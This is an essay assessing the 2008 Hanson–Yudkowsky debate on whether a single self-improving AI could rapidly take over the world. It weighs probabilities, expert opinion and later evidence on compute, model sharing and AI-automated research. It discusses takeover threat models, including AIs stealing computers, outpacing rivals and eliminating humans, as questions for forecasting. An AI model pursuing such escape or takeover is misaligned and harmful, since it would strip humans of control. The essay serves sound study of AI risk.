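In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the "singularity", a loose term for the moment when machines smarter than people begin to transform the world. The journalists who opened the issue were scornful in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). Glenn Zorpette repeated the joke that the singularity was the rapture of the geeks, and John Horgan called it a religious vision. But Zorpette explained in *Waiting for the Rapture* that most of the invited contributors had never publicly accepted or rejected the idea, so they are a fairer sample of informed opinion than his tone suggests.

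These contributors said that AI still could not do what small children do. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking for a short description of what was happening. They wrote that no program came close to doing this and that image understanding was one of AI's great unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks, who designed robots at MIT, listed four abilities that any general AI would need: a two-year-old's skill at recognizing objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred, and strongly suspected true AI would not arrive before 2030.

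Computing power seemed a smaller obstacle. Horgan estimated that a brain with a quadrillion synapses, each handling about ten signals a second, performs 10^16 operations a second, and that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends continued. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) gave a lower threshold, predicting that robots with computers running 10^14 instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that such estimates might be many orders of magnitude too low, because the brain may also compute at scales above and below the single neuron. The observer could expect enough hardware within the century, though nobody knew how to write the software.

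Brain emulation, Hanson's favored route, looked no closer. *The Singularity* (2008), a blog post about the issue, quotes Gerry Rubin, the director of a large laboratory mapping the fruit fly's brain. He called the fly's brain a 20-year problem and said that solving it would take scientists a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. Koch and Tononi thought a replica of the human brain was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Emulation does not require understanding, so Rubin's remark counts only partly against Hanson's guess of two to six decades, but it still gave the observer a reason to doubt that emulation would come first.

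### What the experts thought

IEEE Spectrum also asked ten well-known scientists and technologists about the singularity. *The Singularity* counts only three who expected it within 70 years. Douglas Hofstadter, who built computer models of thinking, doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in it.

Two experts addressed a claim close to Yudkowsky's. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded Palm Computing and then a company that modeled the human cortex, said a rapid chain of machines designing smarter machines would never happen. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that exponential growth eventually runs out of resources. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, denied that powerful AI would arise from a sudden "big bang". He expected machines to improve generation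 by generation under ordinary economic pressure.

The observer should have lowered her estimate because of these opinions, but not by much. Most of the ten were not AI researchers, and each gave only a few sentences. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a skeptic and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." Many people also associated the singularity with uploading one's mind and living forever, which Yudkowsky's argument does not require. Zorpette complained that the debate was too fixated on avoiding death.

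People who studied catastrophes were more worried. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a poll of participants at an Oxford conference in July, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, compared with 1% for nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom urged caution about the results, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend such a conference also probably worry more than most. And the chance of extinction from AI is different from the chance of a local foom, since many AIs together could kill everyone, and a single dominant AI could be friendly.

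Leading AI researchers were skeptical too, though the observer could not have read their conclusions until 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009, and Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August. The panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and people losing control of AI on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

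This report is too late to count as evidence from 2008, but the panelists had held their opinions for some time, so an observer who had asked them in December would probably have heard much the same. She would also have wanted their reasons. Horvitz and Selman suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but they did not give the explanation or a probability. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed too alarmist.

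### Choosing a starting probability

A starting probability depends on what one compares AI with. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for short records estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. Farming and industry each transformed the world, but neither put one group in control of it. That makes zero takeovers in two trials, so the rule gives a 25% chance that the next great transition will put one group in control.

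If the observer adds the rise of humans and counts it as a takeover by one lineage, the figure goes up to 40%. If she instead treats AI as just another technology and compares it with a thousand earlier ones, none of which gave its inventors control of the world, Laplace's formula gives 0.1%. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is right, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of several hundred. This is the same dispute over method, and it explains how two intelligent people could start with such different estimates.

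### Illustration 1: from 1% to 10%

To move from Hanson's upper limit of 1% to Yudkowsky's lower limit of 10%, the observer needs arguments that she would be eleven times more likely to encounter if the claim were true than if it were false.

This is a demanding standard, because clever people can also find good arguments for false claims. If a local foom was coming, Yudkowsky might have had, say, a 90% chance of finding a case as good as the one he made. His case would then justify moving from 1% to 10% only if he had about an 8% chance of making one that good for a false claim. That chance may have been higher, because he had worked on the subject for years and nobody could yet test his conclusions by experiment. If it was 50%, a case this good was only 1.8 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and the observer should move only from 1% to 1.8%.

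Three independent arguments, each a little over 2.2 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, would together supply the factor of eleven. Yudkowsky had more than three arguments, but most of them depended on the same assumption, that the returns to self-improvement are high, so the observer could not simply multiply their factors.

Expert opinion should be weighed the same way. Researchers busy with the methods of 2008 might well have dismissed a true claim about the distant future. If 90% of them would reject a false claim of this kind and 60% would reject a true one, a typical researcher's rejection lowers the odds that the claim is true by only a third.

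### Illustration 2: splitting the claim

The event that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about requires several conditions to be met. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Part of the claim | Skeptical | Middle | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence arrives this century | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Hand-coded AI comes before emulation | 40% | 50% | 80% |
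| It goes from unimportant to overwhelming within two years | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| The rise is local | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| **All four** | **0.4%** | **3.5%** | **23%** |

The sympathetic total is 64 times the skeptical one. Locality accounts for a factor of twelve, and the other three parts together account for a factor of about five.

Different numbers would change these factors, but the two men's positions leave little room for a large gap elsewhere. Both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, so they could differ by at most a factor of two on the first line. Hanson called their disagreement about emulation modest. On speed, he had already published a forecast in IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Econlib (2008), that growth might speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold. In another passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he suggested that the economy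 might begin to double annually within three years of the first visible change, and then grow a million-fold within two more. Someone who can believe that is close to believing in a foom, apart from locality.

The first three figures in the middle column give the observer a 14% chance before she considers locality. She would have to put the chance of a local rise below about 7% to end up under 1%, as Hanson did, or above about 71% to end up over 10%. Either estimate would require a good deal of confidence about how AI projects would compete.

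Calculations like this can mislead. Dividing a claim into more and more parts will make almost anything look improbable, unless the probability of each part is estimated assuming the earlier parts are true. For instance, a very fast rise leaves rivals less time to catch up, so locality should get a higher probability once speed is assumed. The total also leaves out related dangers, such as Shulman's scenario of one group taking over with emulations.

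### Whether a lead would stay local

Since so much depends on locality, the observer should have paid most attention to the early December posts on what AI projects could share. Yudkowsky expanded on his November point that AI projects could rarely use each other's work. Developers could buy a database of chess games, but they couldn't buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a program. He argued that even two AIs with the same source code, seeing an apple for the first time, would each form a concept of it and build further ideas on it in their own private formats. They would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. An AI would therefore find it easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement to a rival with a different design.

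Hanson replied that almost every technology begins with a confusion of styles. Early car makers built cars without worrying about standards, and an industry of suppliers, filling stations and repair shops later grew around common designs. Similarly, a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. A lone AI, he argued, would need a huge advantage to beat a community whose members shared every small gain.

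Yudkowsky was right that the AI programs of 2008 were incompatible, and Hanson was right that industries usually develop standards for sharing as they mature. Which fact matters more depends on when the decisive advance comes. If it comes while AI is still a few incompatible research projects, there will be no standards for sharing, but after decades of commercial use there probably will be. Nobody in 2008 could say which was more likely, though the slow progress that researchers reported suggested a long wait, which slightly favors Hanson.

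Yudkowsky also argued that small leads become large ones when research speeds up. If a country that already has computers built by nanotechnology makes brain emulations that think a thousand times faster than people, a one-day lead over its rivals gives it almost three years of extra research. Hanson doubted that such a leader could do without the rest of the world. He saw no general trend towards local production, since large plants are often cheaper. Doubling a processing plant in every dimension raises its capacity about eightfold and the cost of its machinery about fourfold, so each unit costs about half as much. A project that still needs outside suppliers finds it harder to build an arsenal unnoticed. Hanson's objection is good against a takeover by human researchers, but weaker against one by an AI that can invent its own means of production.

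### The case for favoring Hanson

Hanson could first argue that a startling claim with several conditions should start with a low probability, and that its author bears the burden of raising it. Yudkowsky answered that his forecast was an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds startling but only amounts to not betting on a narrow target. He compared his critics to a man who thinks he has a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he will either win or not, when it takes no special knowledge to predict that he will lose.

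This answers people who assume that change must happen at a comfortable human pace. It does not support a local takeoff, because the prediction that one project will outrun everyone else needs its own evidence. But Hanson's forecast of an economy doubling every month was also startling. Yudkowsky suspected him of demanding more evidence for other people's untested models than for his own, and on this point the suspicion was fair.

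The past record gave Hanson better support. He wrote in December that AI research had shown him "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", and that researchers had spent too much effort on the architecture of systems that lacked content. If powerful insights into the design of minds were common, fifty years of research should have turned up more of them. He had also argued that new feedback loops rarely change the overall rate of growth. In a 2013 post, he was more specific, writing that many dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, while growth had jumped only three times. If "many dozens" means sixty, one factor in twenty was followed by a jump. That rate justifies caution about any particular new factor, but not a figure below 1%.

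The atomic bomb is a more awkward precedent for both sides. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for a few years, as Yudkowsky noted, so a new technology can give one country a decisive military lead. The United States did not use its lead to conquer the world, which fits Hanson's expectations about people, but an AI with alien goals might behave differently.

Specialist opinion also favored Hanson, but an observer who had already considered his arguments should have given it only a little extra weight, because the specialists' reasons overlapped with his. Hawkins's point about experience and training is close to Hanson's argument about content, and Brooks expected the ordinary economic pressures that Hanson studied.

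### The case for favoring Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's strongest argument was that nothing closely resembled a mind that redesigns itself, and that economists had built their models on workers whose minds stay fixed. This makes very low estimates of the chance of a foom hard to defend, though it isn't evidence that one will happen. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the usual comparisons are useless for such a mind, and a 10% chance of a local foom if they are. That scenario alone adds two percentage points to the probability of a local foom, which is already more than Hanson's total estimate.

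The same uncertainty does little to justify an estimate well above 10%. If history and economics are useless here, the observer has to rely on Yudkowsky's theory, which nobody had tested either.

He could also point to several routes to a fast rise. An AI might run on faster chips, rent or steal more computers, copy itself, or find better algorithms. These routes are not independent, because an AI too weak to use the extra resources would fail on all four. If each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would therefore be lower than the 34% that independence would give. Most of the routes are also open to every competitor, so they strengthen the case for speed much more than the case for locality. Stolen computers are a partial exception, since the first AI to seize them could keep them from the others.

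### Three verdicts for December 2008

A reasonable estimate for foom itself was a few percent. Multiplying the 14% from the middle column by a 10% to 40% chance that the rise would be local gives 1.4% to 5.6%. These numbers are judgments, and another careful reader could have settled somewhat outside that range. But Hanson's estimate of less than 1% required more confidence that innovations would spread than the evidence supported. Yudkowsky needed a much stronger argument for locality than incompatible software to justify an estimate above 10%.

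An informed observer should have accepted that growth would probably be fast once machines could do what people do, since both men had good reasons to expect this and disagreed mainly about the details. She should have leaned towards Hanson on locality and on the importance of content. But she had no good reason to agree with him that emulation would come first, given what neuroscientists were saying about the brain.

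The easiest of the three judgments was that the risk deserved work. Both men thought so, and even the skeptical AAAI panel later called for more research on verifying how complex systems behave. The case for this work did not depend on a single AI taking over. Yudkowsky warned that if AIs as a group left people far behind, they might all gain by eliminating the "statue-slow, defenseless" humans. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating some of the parties would endanger those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that such institutions depend largely on people's sense of honor, and that truly selfish police officers would rob and shoot the public. Hanson agreed that evolved instincts help people cooperate in small groups, but said that large-scale cooperation has always relied on institutions. Most economists agreed with him, though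 none of them had studied institutions in which some members think thousands of times faster than others.

People who agreed that somebody should work on the risk still had to decide what kind of work to do. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's fear as being that an AI might grow from unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks, with no moment in between when others could see the danger and destroy it. In that case, its designers would have to get its values right in advance. If growth were gradual and widely shared, laws, insurance and competition could correct many mistakes along the way. An observer who gave foom a few percent chance had reason to want work on both AI values and these institutions.

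### What readers concluded in 2013

When the debate came out as a book in 2013, three readers published differing assessments of it. All three had access to the 2011 debate, so they were judging more than the arguments made in 2008.

In his summary of the debate, included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Kaj Sotala does not name a winner. He writes that the two men failed to agree, and ends with their exchange about whether the visible flaws in human thinking would be easy to fix. His comments along the way are more critical. Yudkowsky had said that evolution searches cumulatively while star formation does not, because one star's success has no effect on the next. Sotala objects that stars form from matter that earlier processes had gathered, so the concept of optimization needs a more rigorous definition.

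The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013) wrote in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that he did not know who was right but found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. He thought Hanson's series of growth modes had too few cases and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. But he also felt that Yudkowsky's "Surprised by Brains" came close to the argument of cranks who say that people laughed at Galileo too.

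Häggström's most interesting criticism concerns Yudkowsky's answer about Engelbart, which was that better word processors soon stop helping because writing may be only 2% of research. Häggström asked whether the remaining 10% would become a bottleneck in the same way if thinking is 90% of an AI's research. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Sotala mentions, makes this precise. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole job becomes 1/[(1 − f) + f/n] times faster. As n grows, this approaches about 1.02 for an f of 2%, 10 for an f of 90% and 100 for an f of 99%. Better thinking alone therefore can't produce unlimited growth while any other step stays slow. Häggström was not sure how conclusively Yudkowsky had answered this.

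Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, sided with Hanson in a 2013 post for Econlib, expecting superintelligence to be gradual and decentralized if it came at all. But he was surprised that Hanson found the idea of superintelligence plausible. Caplan argued that intelligent people don't make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes always level off. His fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it."

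This is a weak basis for judging an event that might leave nobody time to react. A reader called Luke suggested as much by asking whether Caplan would have fled Hiroshima. Another reader, jsalvatier, agreed that self-improvement would stop eventually, but pointed out that it might stop far above the human level. Readers gave two incompatible replies to Caplan's observation about intelligent people. Some said that people do become smarter, through better study habits or tools such as pencil and paper. Others said that people can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could edit its code. Only the second reply helps Yudkowsky, because his argument depends on AI self-improvement being different from everything people have done to improve themselves so far.

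## How the disputed predictions have fared

In September 2012, almost four years after the debate, a program called AlexNet won a contest in labeling photographs. Its five guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, against about 74% for the runner-up. Most researchers date the rise of deep learning from this result. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple units with adjustable connections, on large amounts of data. It has since produced nearly all of the best-known AI systems. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had bet on it in 2008, so the years since then are a fair test of both.

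No foom has happened, so the main claim hasn't been tested directly. But both men also made smaller predictions about how people would build AI and what rival projects could learn from each other, and there is now good evidence on several of these.

### Scoring by surprise

The most careful attempt to score the disputed predictions is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review on Less Wrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. To avoid picking convenient quotations from two long careers, 1a3orn used only the book of the debate, and only predictions on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence. 1a3orn scored each prediction by whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

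This is an informal version of the odds calculation used earlier for the observer of 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely gave probabilities, so the scorer has to guess them. 1a3orn found the search for clear predictions in 700 pages "painful".

| Yudkowsky's side of the dispute | 1a3orn's call in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
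| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson, clearly |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson, clearly |
| Human-made content matters little next to the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | Too unclear, and Yudkowsky probably didn't claim it at the time |

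1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large Hanson win. The three-to-two count shouldn't be given much weight. The two rows on sharing cover nearly the same question, so Hanson gets credit twice for much the same insight. The book also runs to 2013, and some of the quotations behind the row on computing power come from 2011 and 2013, after both men had had time to improve their cases.

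One reviewer of 1a3orn's post was harsher, writing that some people are good at forecasting and others are good at writing things that later look like correct forecasts, which is the skill of astrologers. If people still argue about how a prediction turned out once the time is up, the reviewer argued, it may have been astrology. That is too harsh on the clearer predictions, but it fits those in the last two rows of the table well.

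### Cyc and emulations

Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of everyday knowledge. During the debate he predicted that AIs able to use Cyc's database would arrive well before AIs able to learn from ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was bogus, because a program that stores the sentence "Bob works as an engineer" in logical form knows nothing about engineers.

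Cyc's owners now claim it has 25 million axioms, and the company still has customers who value the ability to check Cyc's reasoning. But language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learned from ordinary writing and do not use Cyc. This is the clearest result in the debate, and Hanson had partly conceded it by 2011, when he wrote that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

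The result on emulations is just as clear. AI has advanced enormously, while 1a3orn judged a working copy of a human brain to be as distant in 2023 as in 2008. This result is weaker evidence, though, because Hanson had only leaned towards emulations. If he gave them, say, a 60% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave them 20%, then Hanson gave AI a 40% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, so the arrival of AI first would favor Yudkowsky by two to one.

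One commenter on the review reversed most of these judgments. The commenter thought language models were impressive toys and hand-written logic was the only real path to AI, so Cyc was a win for Hanson and the growth in computing power proved nothing. 1a3orn agreed that anyone who thinks deep learning is no step towards human-like intelligence can ignore how much computing it took, but rejected that premise. The premise was already doubtful in 2023, and it is much harder to defend now that AI systems do a substantial share of the research at a leading AI company.

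### What rival projects can share

Yudkowsky's predictions about whether AI projects could use each other's work did badly. He expected their designs to stay incompatible, while Hanson expected them to converge.

AI designs have converged. Almost all leading systems are neural networks, and most use the Transformer, a design from 2017. 1a3orn points out that a better Transformer would help with speech, text and images. Engineers also reuse what one network has learned about pictures in other programs. They can merge two image generators trained from the same starting point by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned.

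Several readers disputed this in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. One thought that averaging worked only for image generators and that there was almost no way to transfer knowledge between two language models. The commenter cfoster0 cited research in which averaging also worked for language models if they shared a starting point and the early part of their training. The first reader replied that this condition excludes the vast majority of large models. Another reader would have given Yudkowsky the point, arguing that laboratories mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which would be surprising if knowledge were easy to share.

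Another commenter proposed a test: train one model on text that mentions fact X but never fact Y, train a second on text that mentions Y but never X, and then try to combine their knowledge with little computation. This commenter doubted that it would work. Someone else replied that researchers had joined an image model to a language model using only a linear mapping, a very simple translation between the models' internal representations. The same person expected that an English model and a Japanese one could also be joined with little computation, but knew of nobody who had tried.

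These objections show that Yudkowsky was partly right about machines. They support his conclusion about rivals much less, because a company that is behind can adopt the same published methods and train its own model on the leader's answers without having the leader's weights. Hobbyists were already using GPT-4's answers in 2023 to give some of its abilities to small models that anyone could download.

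One objection may matter more in the future. A commenter argued that the modern equivalent of the AI "source code" Yudkowsky wrote about is the network's weights, not the design that all the laboratories share. An adjustment that improves one network's weights is nearly useless to another network. If an AI one day improves itself mainly by adjusting its own weights, the gains might therefore stay with that AI, as Yudkowsky predicted. So far, most improvements have been methods that people developed and other people can copy.

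### Computing power

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a human-level mind, which left little role for better hardware. In his 2013 report he still expected better algorithms to matter more. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

AlexNet fits Hanson's description almost perfectly. Its main components were already known. Its makers added code that ran on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in leading training runs doubled about every six months. 1a3orn thinks a believer in Yudkowsky's view would have found those years extremely surprising.

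According to one commenter, the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold over this period, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Measured in doublings, that is about 13.3 for computing power and 5.5 for algorithms, so computing power supplied roughly 70% of the combined growth. This is only a rough guide. Another commenter objected that the figure of 44 comes from one narrow task and is weak evidence about software in general. A third cited estimates for computer vision in which computing power grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms reduced the amount needed by between 1.3-fold and tenfold a year. At the top of that range, algorithms would have mattered more.

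Yudkowsky's defenders proposed a thought experiment in which someone sends either today's chips or the 2017 Transformer paper back to 2008. One commenter thought researchers with the paper would get far quite quickly on the hardware they had, while researchers with only the chips might need many years to work out what to do with them. On this account, the scarce resource was researchers' time. 1a3orn conceded a preference for the paper but asked what important AI method had ever worked without a lot of computing power, and nobody in the exchange named one.

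In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed AI's reliance on huge amounts of computing to "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because ordinary researchers were always going to be the ones building AI. 1a3orn also noted that Yudkowsky later called for international law to ban very large clusters of chips, which suggests he had come to take hardware more seriously.

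Another commenter argued that once a large computer has trained a model, a laptop can run it, so thinking takes little compute and only the search for the right program takes a lot. 1a3orn answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning. A fixed, subhuman program running on a 2023 computer is weak evidence that a 2008 computer could run a human-level mind.

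Hanson was right about how people would build AI. But no one yet knows how little hardware a human-level mind needs, and the answer matters a great deal for foom. If such a mind could run on an old desktop, a large data center could run an enormous number of them, and an AI that found the right design could improve greatly without new chips.

The demand for hardware also counted against a scenario that many people associated with Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) recalls that people used to discuss a small team whose system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Yudkowsky had thought a small group was more likely than a large industry to produce real AI, and the Singularity Institute had hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. Large companies with vast chip budgets now build the leading systems and sell access to them, which is much closer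 to the world Hanson described.

### AlphaGo Zero and human content

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. It surpassed centuries of human Go theory after about three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought this fit his hypothesis much better than Hanson's. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to protect the world against sudden gains by AI, but AlphaGo Zero played better without that knowledge.

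Hanson answered that this was a very small piece of evidence. He had always accepted that a narrow tool could make quick progress without much content, and a program that only plays Go is narrow. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and asked anyone who thought the wider world was different to write that assumption down and see whether it held.

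The wider world did turn out to be different, at least at first. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map, had to start by learning from human games. Language models then relied on human data far more heavily. Their makers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and the choice of text matters so much that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 contributors for the data, more than it lists for the architecture. One commenter would have given this row of the table to Hanson because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

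But Hanson had expected that people would have to put in much of an AI's content by hand before it could read and learn for itself. Instead, a fairly simple design absorbed the content from raw text within months. Hanson was right that content matters, and Yudkowsky was right that a good general learner can pick it up quickly. The consequences for a foom are mixed. Rival companies can train on much the same public text, so content gives none of them a lasting lead. But a new AI doesn't need decades to catch up with human knowledge, so the need for content protects against a foom less than Hanson thought.

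A commenter on 1a3orn's review observed that AlphaGo Zero went from no skill at Go to far beyond human level without redesigning itself. It needed only a way to produce its own training data. If something similar worked for general reasoning, very fast growth would not require an AI that can do AI theory, the threshold Yudkowsky had set. One success in a board game can't show that it would work, because a program can immediately check who has won a game of Go but can't check most scientific ideas so easily.

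### Did deep learning go further than Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky prefers to interpret the results as showing that he was too cautious. He told Ngo that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between himself and Hanson. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture and handled a wider range of subjects than Yudkowsky had argued was possible. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each field.

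This argument has some merit. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, combined a search procedure with two different networks, whereas GPT-3 is mostly one very large Transformer. In a discussion of AlphaGo Zero, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex would push him towards Yudkowsky. Language models have since provided a good part of that record.

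Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars despite having no "Car Design Cortex" to match their visual cortex. 1a3orn searched the book of the debate for this argument and did not find it. Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI able to do research in biology would need a broad mind that could also learn many other jobs. A broad mind need not have a simple design. He also guessed in 2011 that about ten large insights were missing. 1a3orn thought recent progress looked more like Hanson's many small improvements, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as crediting GPT-4 to a hundred little things. A commenter disagreed, describing the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as mainly more computing power plus the engineering needed to use it. If so, the step involved hardly any new insight, large or small.

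Another reader replied to Yudkowsky that deep learning didn't lie on his line and contradicted both men's models in different ways. That reader's view fits the evidence better. Hanson did not expect raw data and a general design to work, and Yudkowsky did not expect success to depend on giant data centers and humanity's writings. One commenter on the review gave Yudkowsky an "obvious advantage" on short timelines and very general architectures, and gave Hanson the same on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The credit for timelines is generous, because Yudkowsky had insisted in the debate that nobody knew which decade AI would arrive in. Still, Hanson's expectation of a century or more looks much worse.

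The same question came up in 2022, when Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members took Yudkowsky's warnings very seriously. Garfinkel thought that newcomers knew Yudkowsky's contributions but not his failures. His impression was that some "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. In the discussion he added that nobody had built anything important on Yudkowsky's early designs for a general AI.

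Critics in the thread were amazed that anyone could see a decade of deep learning as a triumph for Hanson. Garfinkel did not want to defend Hanson's performance as a whole, and he listed Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc and for many separate modules as mistakes. But he thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content was closer to correct. He also thought the arguments for a small team's AI taking over the world from a basement had never justified much confidence.

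Another reply was that most people who now study the dangers of AI came to the subject because of Yudkowsky, so events must have vindicated him. Garfinkel answered with a hypothetical in which someone in 2020 puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Russia then invades Ukraine, and everyone else raises their estimate, though not to anywhere near 50%. The early warning may have contained a valuable insight, but the change of opinion doesn't show that 50% was a reasonable estimate. The same reasoning applies to Hanson's figure of less than 1%. Events can be evidence against both men's estimates, and a reader who moves from 1% to 5% still disagrees with both.

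Second-hand verdicts also need to be read with care. One participant wrote that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered Hanson's predictions in the debate particularly bad. The participant later added the correction that Christiano thought Hanson had come off better than Yudkowsky on sudden jumps and competition between projects.

### Whether anyone has pulled ahead

If one AI project naturally leaves the others behind, the gap at the front should be growing. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models.

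This strongly supports Hanson's description of the industry so far. Ideas leak, designs are similar and several companies can afford the hardware. Still, outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and a company might be further ahead with a model it has not released.

A short lead would also matter more if research sped up. Suppose the leading company's AI makes its research ten times faster, and its nearest rival reaches the same point four months later. By then the leader has done work that would have taken forty months at the old pace. Yudkowsky used this argument in 2008 about brain emulations, and events since 2024 have not refuted it, because no company has yet had such a speed-up. Hanson would answer that the leader's discoveries leak during those four months. Discoveries have leaked so far, but people made most of them, at a speed that other people could follow.

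### How much of the research AI does

The part of the debate about recursion now has some direct evidence. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some doubt. Yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic finds no sustained AI-driven doubling of the rate of progress.

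These findings are compatible, as Amdahl's law shows. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do at least half of the work, even if it did it instantly. The law is only a rough fit, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead, and a share of research projects isn't the same as a share of the time they take.

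Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) examined the feedback loops themselves and judged them "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, k is still below 1, but nobody can yet calculate when it will pass 1, as Fermi did for his reactor. Regular measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research could give some warning. They are also the closest anyone has come to the estimate of returns that Hanson and Yudkowsky lacked in 2008.

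The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each round of training takes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the fact that training a leading model takes about three months. If that is still true when AI can do all AI research, only three full rounds fit into ten months, and simple models suggest that an explosion would probably take longer than ten months. If training takes a month or less by then, at least ten rounds fit, and an explosion within ten months becomes much more plausible. Improvements that don't require retraining could make it faster still. These are modelling results, not observations, but even the slower case could fall within the two years that Yudkowsky allowed for a foom.

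Some evidence counts against a very sudden rise. Yudkowsky had also argued that the distance between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI should pass Einstein almost as soon as it reaches the dull person's level. One reader thought chess, Go and other games supported him, because programs had gone from worse than people to better within years, and sometimes months. Another replied that the test is whether programs crossed the human range much faster than they approached it, and that they had usually moved through it fairly smoothly. That pattern fits Hanson's view better, though none of those programs could use its skill to improve itself.

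### Why the central prediction is still open

Yudkowsky's main claim concerned an AI that can do AI research without people. Until such a system exists, most observations fit both his view and Hanson's. Amdahl's law helps explain why, since automating the last few percent of research can add far more speed than automating the first half. If the remaining human work limits the overall speed, progress could look fairly ordinary until shortly before it accelerates dramatically. It could also stay ordinary if the last few percent prove very hard to automate, or if experiments and chip factories limit its speed.

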